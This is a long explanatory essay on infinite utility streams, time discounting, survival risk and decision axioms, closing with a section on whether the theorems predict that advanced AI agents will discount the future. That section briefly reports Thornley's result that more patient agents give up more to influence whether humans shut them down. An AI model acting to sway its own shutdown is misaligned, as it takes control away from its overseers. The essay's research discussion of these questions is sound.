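In the discussion of Ord's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why anyone should maximise expected utility after rejecting an axiom that helps to justify it. Ord replied that the axiom is plainly false when some outcomes are worth infinitely more than others, and assumed that another justification could be found. *Surreal Decisions*, by Chen and Rubio, offers one that uses John Conway's *surreal numbers*. This larger system contains a copy of every ordered field that forms a set, including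 the hyperreals (nLab, *surreal number*). The paper proves a representation theorem for surreal utilities and shows that the theory respects dominance reasoning even when values are infinite.

Chen and Rubio's slides, *Great Expectations*, show a problem with using ordinary infinity as a utility. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of an infinite good and an equally large bad, and another offers a 90 per cent chance of the good and a 10 per cent chance of the bad. The second is clearly better, but both expected values are infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If the good is instead worth the infinite number ω and the bad −ω, the gambles are worth 0 and 0.8ω, so the second ranks higher.

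Chen and Rubio use the same arithmetic to answer an objection to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes belief in God worthwhile. With ordinary infinity, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same infinite expected value as believing. In their theory, believing outright is better than any such gamble. They conclude that the wager is coherent, but that what a person should do still depends on how probable that person finds God's existence and the alternatives.

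None of this determines the value of a stream. An agent giving (1, −2, 3, −4, ...) a surreal utility must still decide whether the stream is better than nothing. If single periods can have infinite value, adding them up also creates a new problem. Ord notes that a reward of ω in every period would naturally total ω × ω = ω². But (1, 3, 5, ...) totals n² after n periods, so it also totals ω² overall, despite being worse in every period.

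Even when a gamble has only finite prizes, its expected value can depend on the order of addition. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses contributes 1 to the expected value, so adding toss by toss gives ω. Ord adds by the size of the prize and gets 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ..., which is the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. The two series differ only in their zeros. Both sums are infinite, but every prize is finite, so an agent that gave up a guaranteed outcome worth either sum to take the gamble would be certain to regret it.

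Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, objects to Bostrom's dependence on an arbitrary ultrafilter and compares expected utilities instead. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, describes this method, which Bostrom and Christopher Meacham also proposed, as calculating the expected value at each location and then comparing gambles by these values. If the locations are periods, an even chance of (2, 0, 2, 0, ...) or (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) has an expected reward of 1 in every period, so it is better than a certain 0.9 forever. Hyperreal totals give the same answer under every ultrafilter, but this method needs neither an ultrafilter nor a value for each stream. It doesn't help with the alternating pair, because nothing there is uncertain and the expected rewards are the same as the actual ones.

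### What a larger number system cannot change

Basu and Mitra's theorem is about the scores, so changing the number system is enough to avoid it. Pivato cites a 1960 result by John Chipman that every complete ordering can be represented by lexicographic utilities, which can be infinitely long lists of numbers. Svensson's orderings therefore have such scores. Hyperreal totals also allow arithmetic, so an agent can say that one stream is twice as good as another, or better by 7.

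The theorems of Diamond, Zame and Lauwers concern the ordering itself, so they hold whatever utilities represent it. Lauwers points out that a representation of a non-constructive ordering is itself non-constructive. An agent with a complete set of hyperreal totals therefore relies on an ultrafilter that nobody can specify. Ord concedes that someone who only wants to rank streams would probably find the overtaking criterion simpler.

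## Is discounting for the chance of not surviving a form of impatience?

Sidgwick allowed one reason for giving the future less weight, which is that we are less sure of it. An agent that may not live to receive a later reward has this reason even if it considers dates irrelevant. Suppose that at the end of every period it has the same chance h of dying, and that it receives nothing afterwards. To reach period t it has to survive t − 1 of these risks, which has a probability of (1 − h)ᵗ⁻¹. The expected total of its rewards, with no discounting, is therefore

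x₁ + (1 − h)x₂ + (1 − h)²x₃ + ...

This is a discounted sum with a discount factor of 1 − h. If h is 0.1, the agent ranks plans exactly as an immortal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would, and its ranking satisfies all of Koopmans's axioms.

*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari 1965) brought this reasoning into the economics of saving. Yaari's formula multiplies the utility of consumption at each age by the probability of being alive then and by a separate factor for time preference. In 1979 Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal applied the idea to successive generations, with human extinction in place of one person's death. The best-known figure comes from the Stern Review, Nicholas Stern's 2007 report on the economics of climate change, which rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds but discounted well-being by 0.1 per cent a year for the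 risk of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium.

### Two reasons for the same weights

Whether such an agent is impatient depends on what we take a stream to be. If a stream is a plan that the agent may not live to complete, the agent prefers (5, 1, 2, 2, ...) to (1, 5, 2, 2, ...) and so violates finite anonymity. It wants the 5 early only because it might die before receiving it later. The agent has no such preference if a stream is what it actually receives. With a constant h, it is certain to die at some point, so every life it might have is finite, and it ranks these lives by their undiscounted totals, regardless of the order of the rewards.

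The two attitudes produce different weights when the risk changes. If a new treatment lowers h from 0.1 to 0.05, the weight on the 20th period rises from 0.135 to 0.377 for an agent that discounts only for the risk of death, but stays at 0.135 for an agent that was never at risk and discounts at 0.9 out of impatience. Many agents presumably discount for both reasons, and as long as the risk stays the same, their choices between plans reveal only the product of Yaari's two factors. A discount factor of 0.9 could come entirely from mortality, or from a 95 per cent chance of survival combined with a time-preference factor of about 0.947.

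Some philosophers would also keep time and probability separate in the calculations. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit object to discounting for time "rather than" for probability. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, calls this a false choice, because a discount for probability is itself a positive discount rate, and using one is an easier way to compare policies than working out the value of every possible outcome. Mintz-Woo extends the argument from extinction to any event after which it no longer matters which policy we chose. The discount factor is then the probability that the policy still makes the difference we expected.

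Mintz-Woo also hopes that, with a small positive rate, people alive now will not have to sacrifice too much for the future. A rate as low as Stern's does little to help. Suppose that giving up one unit of well-being this year produces a gain of α in every later year. At Stern's annual risk of 0.1 per cent, the expected gain is 999α, so the sacrifice is worthwhile whenever α is more than about a thousandth. The expected return is no longer infinite, but Arrow's objection to equal treatment keeps most of its force.

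### When is the expected total finite?

The expected total of (1, 1, 1, ...) is the sum of the probabilities of reaching each period, which is also the agent's expected lifespan. With a constant risk h per period, it is 1/h, or 1,000 years at Stern's rate. If this sum is finite and rewards are bounded, every plan has a finite expected total. If the sum is infinite, (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both have infinite expected totals, so comparing totals again fails to rank the second stream above the first.

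An agent that does not know h can have an infinite expected lifespan even though it is certain to die eventually. If it considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, its probability of surviving t risks is the average of (1 − h)ᵗ over that range:

∫₀¹ (1 − h)ᵗ dh = 1/(t + 1).

These probabilities go to zero, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., grows without limit because values of h near 0, though unlikely, imply very long lives. An agent that gives these values less credence can have a finite expected lifespan. If the probability density of h is 2h instead of uniform, the chance of surviving t risks is 2/((t + 1)(t + 2)), and the expected lifespan is 2 periods.

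So the convergence depends on how confident the agent is that the risk will never be very small. Stern's fixed rate implies that humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years, roughly how long agriculture has existed. If we give 10 per cent credence to an annual risk of 0.001 per cent and the remaining 90 per cent to Stern's figure, the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about 9 per cent, and the expected duration rises from 1,000 years to 10,900. Discounting at the weighted average of the two risks would give only about 1,110 years. A single rate is therefore a poor summary of uncertainty about the rate, and a planner who insists on one treats a long future as so unlikely that it gets almost as little weight as an impatient planner would give it.

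The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on fall quickly at first and slowly later, as in hyperbolic discounting, but they need not make the agent abandon its plans. Suppose it can have 5 in period two or 8 in period three. In period one these are worth 5/2 and 8/3, so it plans to take the 8. If it restarted the weights at 1 in period two, the 8 would be worth only 4 and it would take the 5. But surviving one risk is evidence that h is low, which raises the agent's probability of surviving the next from 1/2 to 2/3. The 8 is then worth 5.33, so the agent keeps to its plan. It uses the same rule in both periods, maximising the expected total given what it knows.

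Even with an infinite expected lifespan, the agent can compare some streams by their expected difference. For example, overtaking cannot rank (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), but the first stream is better by 1 if the agent dies at the end of an odd period and worse by 1 if it dies at the end of an even one. With h uniform, the probability of dying at the end of period n is 1/(n(n + 1)), so death is more likely in an odd period, and the first stream is better by about 0.39 in expectation. If h is known to be 0.1, it is better by about 0.05. This method still fails for some pairs, such as those in which the lead keeps switching between the streams and grows in proportion to n.

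Any nonzero chance of living forever makes the expected lifespan infinite. If that chance is one in a million, an extra 0.01 in every period has a higher expected value than an extra billion in the first period. The agent must also decide how to rank the infinite streams it might receive, and the theorems apply to that ranking. Chichilnisky's function can be read as a way to limit these problems, with γ as the chance of never dying and the limit of the stream as the value of an endless life. But this values an endless life by its long-run level instead of its total, so any finite gain within that life adds no value.

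Rewards must also be bounded, or at least grow slowly. At Stern's rate, rewards that grow by more than about 0.1 per cent a year have an infinite expected total. If the entries measure the combined well-being of everyone alive in each generation, population growth alone could make the expected total infinite.

### Can attitudes to risk rule out impatience?

The agent so far has cared only about its expected total. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, considers agents that are also averse to risk in the total itself, and finds that some plausible axioms leave them no room for pure time preference. The theorem is about an agent with a finite planning horizon that is time-consistent, satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and ranks streams it is certain to receive by adding up a utility for each period. It uses three further axioms:

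- *Strict intertemporal risk aversion*. Suppose a worker is indifferent between a contract with a short holiday in each of two years and one with a long holiday in the first year and none in the second. The worker must prefer either contract to a coin toss between long then short and short then none.
- *Risk stationarity*. The agent ranks gambles between streams the same way whether they begin in this period or the next. (A shared final outcome keeps the streams the same length.)
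- *Timing indifference*. The agent does not care when it learns the result of a gamble if it cannot act on the information.

An agent satisfies all of these conditions if and only if its discount factor is exactly 1 and it values a gamble at

−(1/ξ) ln E[e^(−ξU)],

where E is the expected value, U is the undiscounted total of utility and ξ is a positive number measuring aversion to risk. The theorem excludes a preference for later rewards as well as for earlier ones.

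The problem with discounting is that it can make a risk-averse agent value information it can't use. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the risk-aversion parameter ξ is 0.1, and a coin toss determines whether utility in period two is 0 or 10. If the toss takes place in period two, the agent values the gamble at 3.80 then, which is worth 3.42 in period one. If the toss takes place in period one, the agent faces discounted utilities of 0 and 9 and values the gamble at 3.52, because the allowance for risk is a smaller share of smaller stakes. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.1 units of period-one utility to learn the result early. Lowering ξ to 0.09 in period two would remove the difference, but the agent would then judge the same gamble differently at different dates, which violates risk stationarity.

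To keep discounting, an agent has to give up one of the axioms. Traeger points out that a model common in finance, named after Larry Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil, gives up timing indifference. The simplest choice is to set ξ to zero, as standard discounted expected utility does. Traeger considers this a knife-edge case, since any aversion to risk in the total brings the conflict back. The case is still coherent, and it includes the agent at the start of this section that maximises its expected total. The theorem gives that agent no reason to be patient, because it applies only to agents that already accept that risk in the total is bad in itself.

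The theorem also does not contradict Koopmans, whose agent has an infinite horizon. Traeger concedes that the undiscounted formula does not generally converge as the horizon grows, but argues that a finite horizon is more realistic because the foreseeable effects of any action eventually blur. If two options lead to the same future after some date, dropping that shared future never changes their ranking, so the exact horizon does not matter. This is a good answer for options that eventually lead to the same future, but it does not rank options that differ forever, which caused the original problem. For the infinite case, Traeger reports Epstein's 1992 observation that a similar separation of attitudes to risk and to time conflicts with positive discounting unless the agent evaluates risk period by period.

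An agent of Traeger's kind can still give later rewards less weight. Suppose it will certainly get a utility of 5 in period one, has an even chance of 4 or 6 in period two, and has an even chance of 0 or 10 in period three, with the two gambles independent. With ξ at 0.1, the three periods are worth 5, 4.95 and 3.80, as if the agent had weighted their expected utilities by 1, 0.99 and 0.76. Traeger proves that such weights always fall over time if the periods are independent and the uncertainty about utility grows while its average stays the same. As with survival, the weights depend on the risk, so if the agent learned that period three would certainly bring 5, that period's weight would return to 1.

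We can also apply the formula to an uncertain lifespan with a utility of 1 in every period, although Traeger's horizon is finite. When h is uniform, the expected lifespan is infinite, but an agent with ξ at 0.1 values this prospect at only about 2.8 certain periods. Risk aversion therefore removes the infinite value, but it has drawbacks. The same agent would rather have seven certain periods than an even chance of eternal life or no life. If it is sure to live forever, it is also indifferent between (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...), because both totals are infinite.

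### When the agent's choices change the risk

A fixed discount factor treats the chance of survival as something the agent cannot affect. Mintz-Woo allows discounting for an event only if the event comes from outside the model and, once it has happened, the value of what follows is the same whichever option the agent chose. A large asteroid impact that nobody can prevent meets both conditions. A catastrophe that climate policy makes more or less likely does not come from outside a model of climate policy, so the discount rate should not include its probability.

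Suppose humanity gets a reward of 1 every year and faces an annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, so the expected total is 1,000. A policy would reduce every year's reward by 5 per cent and lower the risk to 0.09 per cent. The expected total would rise to 0.95/0.0009, or about 1,056, so the policy is worthwhile. A planner who keeps the discount factor at 0.999 for both options counts the lost reward but not the lower risk, and rejects the policy because the total falls from 1,000 to 950.

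The value of reducing the risk depends greatly on whether the reduction lasts. Removing the risk for a single year, and leaving it unchanged in every later year, adds exactly 1 to the expected total. It saves a future worth 1/h with probability h, and the product is 1 for any h.

The choice of discount rate has large effects in climate economics. The Stern Review's estimate of the damage from each tonne of carbon was about ten times that of the economist William Nordhaus. In a calculation Traeger cites, Nordhaus attributes the Review's high estimate to its assumptions about discounting. But both sides were arguing about a rate that doesn't depend on how much we emit. Traeger conjectures that an agent averse to risk in the total might cut emissions even more than the Stern Review recommends, because doubling or tripling the stock of greenhouse gases would make the future climate much less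 predictable. The agent would place extra value on policies that avoid this uncertainty, and on projects that bring most of their benefits when things go badly.

Once choices affect survival, the agent also has to decide how good a period must be to be better than not existing. Suppose one option gives 1 per period with a 1 per cent risk of death, and another gives 1.2 with a 2 per cent risk. If being dead is as good as a reward of 0 per period, their expected totals are 100 and 60, so the safer option is better. If being dead is as good as a reward of 0.9, the options are worth only 0.1 and 0.3 more per period than being dead, so the totals are 10 and 15 and the riskier option is better. If both options had the same risk, changing the value of being dead would change both totals equally and not affect the ranking. An agent that sums undiscounted rewards over a fixed horizon doesn't have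 to settle this question, and an agent whose choices affect survival can't settle it by choosing a discount factor.

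## Do the theorems predict that advanced AI agents will be impatient?

The theorems apply to machines as much as to people and planners, so they suggest that capable AI agents will discount the future. The argument is that capable agents will have coherent preferences, agents with coherent preferences satisfy the axioms, and the axioms imply discounting. Few writers, if any, defend the whole argument, but its first premise is common in work on AI safety. How patient these agents are could affect whether people can turn them off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved, under certain assumptions, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether humans shut it down.

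### What follows from coherence?

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reconstructs the usual starting point as the claim that an agent, whatever it cares about, does best by giving those things consistent numerical values and maximising the expected sum. Support for this claim comes from cases where an agent can be exploited, like those in Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each exchange until it has the item it started with and less money.

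Some evidence suggests that AI systems become more coherent as they reason more. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Tak and colleagues tested language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity). They found widespread violations, but substantially fewer when models used additional reasoning.

If coherence means maximising expected utility over all infinite streams, a coherent agent has a real-valued utility for every stream. By Basu and Mitra's argument, such an agent must be impatient about at least one pair of periods if it also satisfies strong Pareto. This version of the inference needs neither stationarity nor sup continuity.

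But the risk of exploitation may not force an agent to maximise expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley finds no proof that it does among the results people usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility from its four axioms and does not involve exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated strategies, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down, as the agent using the catching-up criterion did.

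One exchange in the comments on Thornley's post is mostly about what to call a "coherence theorem". A commenter objected that one could equally deny that there are voting impossibility theorems, because people dispute the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley replied that earlier authors had defined a coherence theorem as one that links failing to maximise expected utility with dominated strategies, and that no theorem does this.

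*Why Not Subagents?* offers the more substantial reply that an agent with incomplete preferences often has reason to make a contract that completes them. We can apply this to an agent that uses the catching-up criterion. It prefers (1.5, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) to (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) but cannot rank either against (0, 2, 0, 2, ...). Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers it gets. After heads, it holds (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and can exchange it for (0, 2, 0, 2, ...). After tails, it holds (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and can exchange it for (1.5, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). If it commits beforehand to accept whichever offer it gets, it has the same chance of ending up with (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) as if it always refused, but otherwise gets 1.5 in the first period instead of 1. To make this gain, it has to act as if (0, 2, 0, 2, ...) ranked between the other two.

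The reply gives an agent a reason to fill some gaps in its ordering, but not to fill them impatiently. Svensson's orderings are complete and satisfy finite anonymity, so completeness and transitivity do not imply discounting.

The cited theorems also don't contain a stationarity axiom. A trader could exploit some agents that violate stationarity. If an agent restarts its weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on in every period, the trader can charge it to swap an early reward for a larger, later one, and then charge it again to swap back. But this is a reason for the agent to keep to its plans, which it can do without stationarity or impatience.

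Koopmans and Diamond also used a different continuity axiom from the one in expected utility theory. Theirs concerns small changes in rewards, not in the probabilities of a gamble. An agent that prefers (0, 1, 1, ...) to (c, c, c, ...) for every c below 1, but not when c is 1, violates their axiom, yet it has no cycle of preferences that a trader could exploit. More generally, Andrews notes that coherence does not restrict which objective explains an agent's behaviour.

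### Patient choice with finitely many states

The theorems also concern rankings of a very large set of streams, and many decision problems produce only simple ones. In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the agent's current state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of its next state. A *stationary policy* always takes the same action in the same state. (This is a different idea from the stationarity axiom.)

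Consider an agent that is either rested or tired. When rested, it can work hard, which pays 2 and leaves it tired, or work gently, which pays 1.05 and leaves it rested. When tired, it gets 0 and recovers. Starting rested, its two stationary policies produce these streams:

Hard work: (2, 0, 2, 0, ...)

Gentle work: (1.05, 1.05, 1.05, 1.05, ...)

With a discount factor of γ, hard work is worth 2/(1 − γ²) and gentle work is worth 1.05/(1 − γ). Hard work is slightly better at γ = 0.9, by 10.53 to 10.50, but gentle work is better whenever γ is above about 0.905. An agent can therefore choose gentle work because it is better for every γ close enough to 1, without adopting a particular value of γ.

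David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) attributes this to there being only finitely many stationary policies that do not randomise. The discounted value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of any two policies either coincide or cross only finitely often. Once γ passes the last crossing, the ranking of the policies no longer changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the discount factors as divided into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

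Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, connects this with the axioms for ranking streams. Any stream of expected rewards from a stationary policy is the sum of a repeating cycle and a remainder with a finite total. If two such streams have different long-run averages, the one with the higher average is better. If their averages are the same, the difference between their running totals settles into a cycle, and the agent can compare the streams by the average of that difference. This method ranks pairs such as (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) as equal, whereas comparing running totals leaves them unranked. The resulting ranking is complete for these streams and satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity. Jonsson proves that it is the only ranking that satisfies these three axioms and three further conditions, one of which is continuity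 in a metric like Svensson's.

Most of the impossibility proofs need streams that never arise here. Basu and Mitra's proof uses uncountably many streams, and Diamond's staircase has infinitely many, ever finer steps. Koopmans's derivation is an exception, because it needs only streams that are eventually constant, and two states are enough to produce those. A patient agent avoids Koopmans's conclusion by rejecting sup continuity. The agent loses little by this in a single problem, since it can still assign numbers to its finitely many deterministic stationary policies.

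However, a finite number of states does not guarantee a best policy. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) studies agents that plan for the worst case because they are unsure of the transition probabilities. It constructs a problem in which the best choice keeps changing as the discount factor approaches 1, so no policy is optimal for all factors near 1. The number of states may also be infinite. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if an agent's preferences depend on its history and that history is included in its internal state, there may be uncountably many states even if the environment has finitely many.

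### Which axiom produces the discount factor?

Pitis's main result derives a discount factor from preferences. The agent satisfies expected utility theory and *dynamic consistency*, which requires it to rank plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. Its utilities before and after the action therefore rank all gambles over plans alike. Two utility functions that do this can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so

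value before = r + γ × (value after).

Here r is the reward and γ is the ratio between the two units. Both may depend on the state and the action. The earlier axioms do not keep γ below 1, and Pitis allows it to exceed 1 for some actions, such as investments. A further axiom, *horizon continuity*, limits how long γ can stay above 1. If an agent follows one policy for n periods and another from then on, then as n grows, the value must approach that of following the first policy forever. Pitis describes this axiom as a mild version of impatience, so the long-run discounting comes from an assumption about the distant future.

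*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over finite histories. Its *temporal γ-indifference* axiom fixes how much a delay matters. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two histories an agent will have, and one must begin with an extra hour of waiting. If γ is 1, the agent does not care which history is delayed, even if it greatly prefers one of them. If γ is below 1, it would rather delay the worse one. The axiom allows every value from 0 to 1, including 1.

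They also show that replacing this axiom with the *memoryless* axiom, which is stationarity for gambles over finite histories, allows γ to be above 1. A stronger axiom, *additivity*, makes γ exactly 1. Stationarity alone therefore does not make an agent discount. In Koopmans's 1972 theorem, the discount factor had to be below 1 because the weights on infinitely many periods had to have a finite sum.

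Bowling and colleagues avoid that requirement by preferring one policy to another if, from some date on, its expected total is always at least as high. When γ is 1, this is the catching-up criterion, so the agent can be patient but will leave some pairs of policies unranked. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) calls this comparison natural but only one of several choices.

Other recent work does not require discounting either. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the indifference axiom to a single fixed discount factor and allows that factor to be 1. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) question whether the expected sum of rewards is the right measure for agents that never stop learning.

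In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) still allows discount factors above 1 and examines agents that choose at random but favour better actions. In one example, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a risky action has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. An agent that always picks the best action takes the safe one forever and gets a value of 20. If an agent's choices are random enough, the equation for its value has no finite solution. Horizon continuity again rules out such cases.

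| Source | Axiom | Values of γ it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Dynamic consistency | Any positive value |
| Pitis | Dynamic consistency and horizon continuity | Above 1 for some actions, with discounting in the long run |
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | 0 to 1, including 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Memoryless | Values above 1 as well |
| Bowling and colleagues | Additivity | Exactly 1 |
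| *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* | Fixed discount indifference | One fixed value above 0 and up to 1, including 1 |

### The discount factor in training

Engineers often train agents with a discount factor below 1, usually for practical reasons. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack" for keeping infinite sums finite. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training with a lower factor is generally more stable, even if the objective has no discounting. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents by their long-run average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, since a factor close enough to 1 leads to the same best policy.

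We can therefore infer little about a trained agent's preferences from the discount factor used in training. In the two-state problem, a perfectly trained agent works gently whether that factor was 0.91 or 0.9999. More generally, Pitis (2019) proved that if an agent satisfies the seven axioms and has an optimal policy, then for any fixed factor below 1, some reward function makes the same policy optimal. A very patient agent and an impatient one with different rewards could therefore have the same optimal behaviour.

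The periods discounted in training may also have little to do with calendar time. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the discount to the steps a language model takes while answering a question. This encourages the model to reach a correct answer in fewer steps, which is not the same as preferring a benefit this year to a larger one next year.

Researchers have tested trained language models more directly by offering them choices between earlier and later payments. *EconEvals* (2025) asks models to choose, for a user, between $100 now and another sum one month to five years later, and calculates the annual interest rate that best fits the answers. But a positive rate does not necessarily show impatience about well-being, because the user could invest the money. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not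 respond to delays and payments as standard discounting predicts.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model's explanation of its choices was that it has no preferences of its own and had estimated a discount rate typical of people. This explanation may not describe how the model chose, but if it is accurate, the test measured the model's beliefs about human impatience. None of these results shows that models discount because they have become coherent.

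### How much impatience would the axioms require?

An AI agent could satisfy all of Koopmans's axioms and still have a discount factor of 0.9999. A reward would then lose half its weight only if it were delayed by about 6,900 periods, which is 19 years if a period is a day and 6,900 years if it is a year. With a factor of 0.999999, the delay would have to be about 693,000 periods.

The axioms allow any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and do not fix the length of a period, so they put no useful limit on how far ahead an agent plans. Small differences in the factor also matter greatly when it is close to 1. As Pitis (2019) points out, raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless stream of rewards by more than 10 per cent. To predict that an AI agent will neglect the next century, we would need evidence about its discount factor, which the theorems cannot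 provide.
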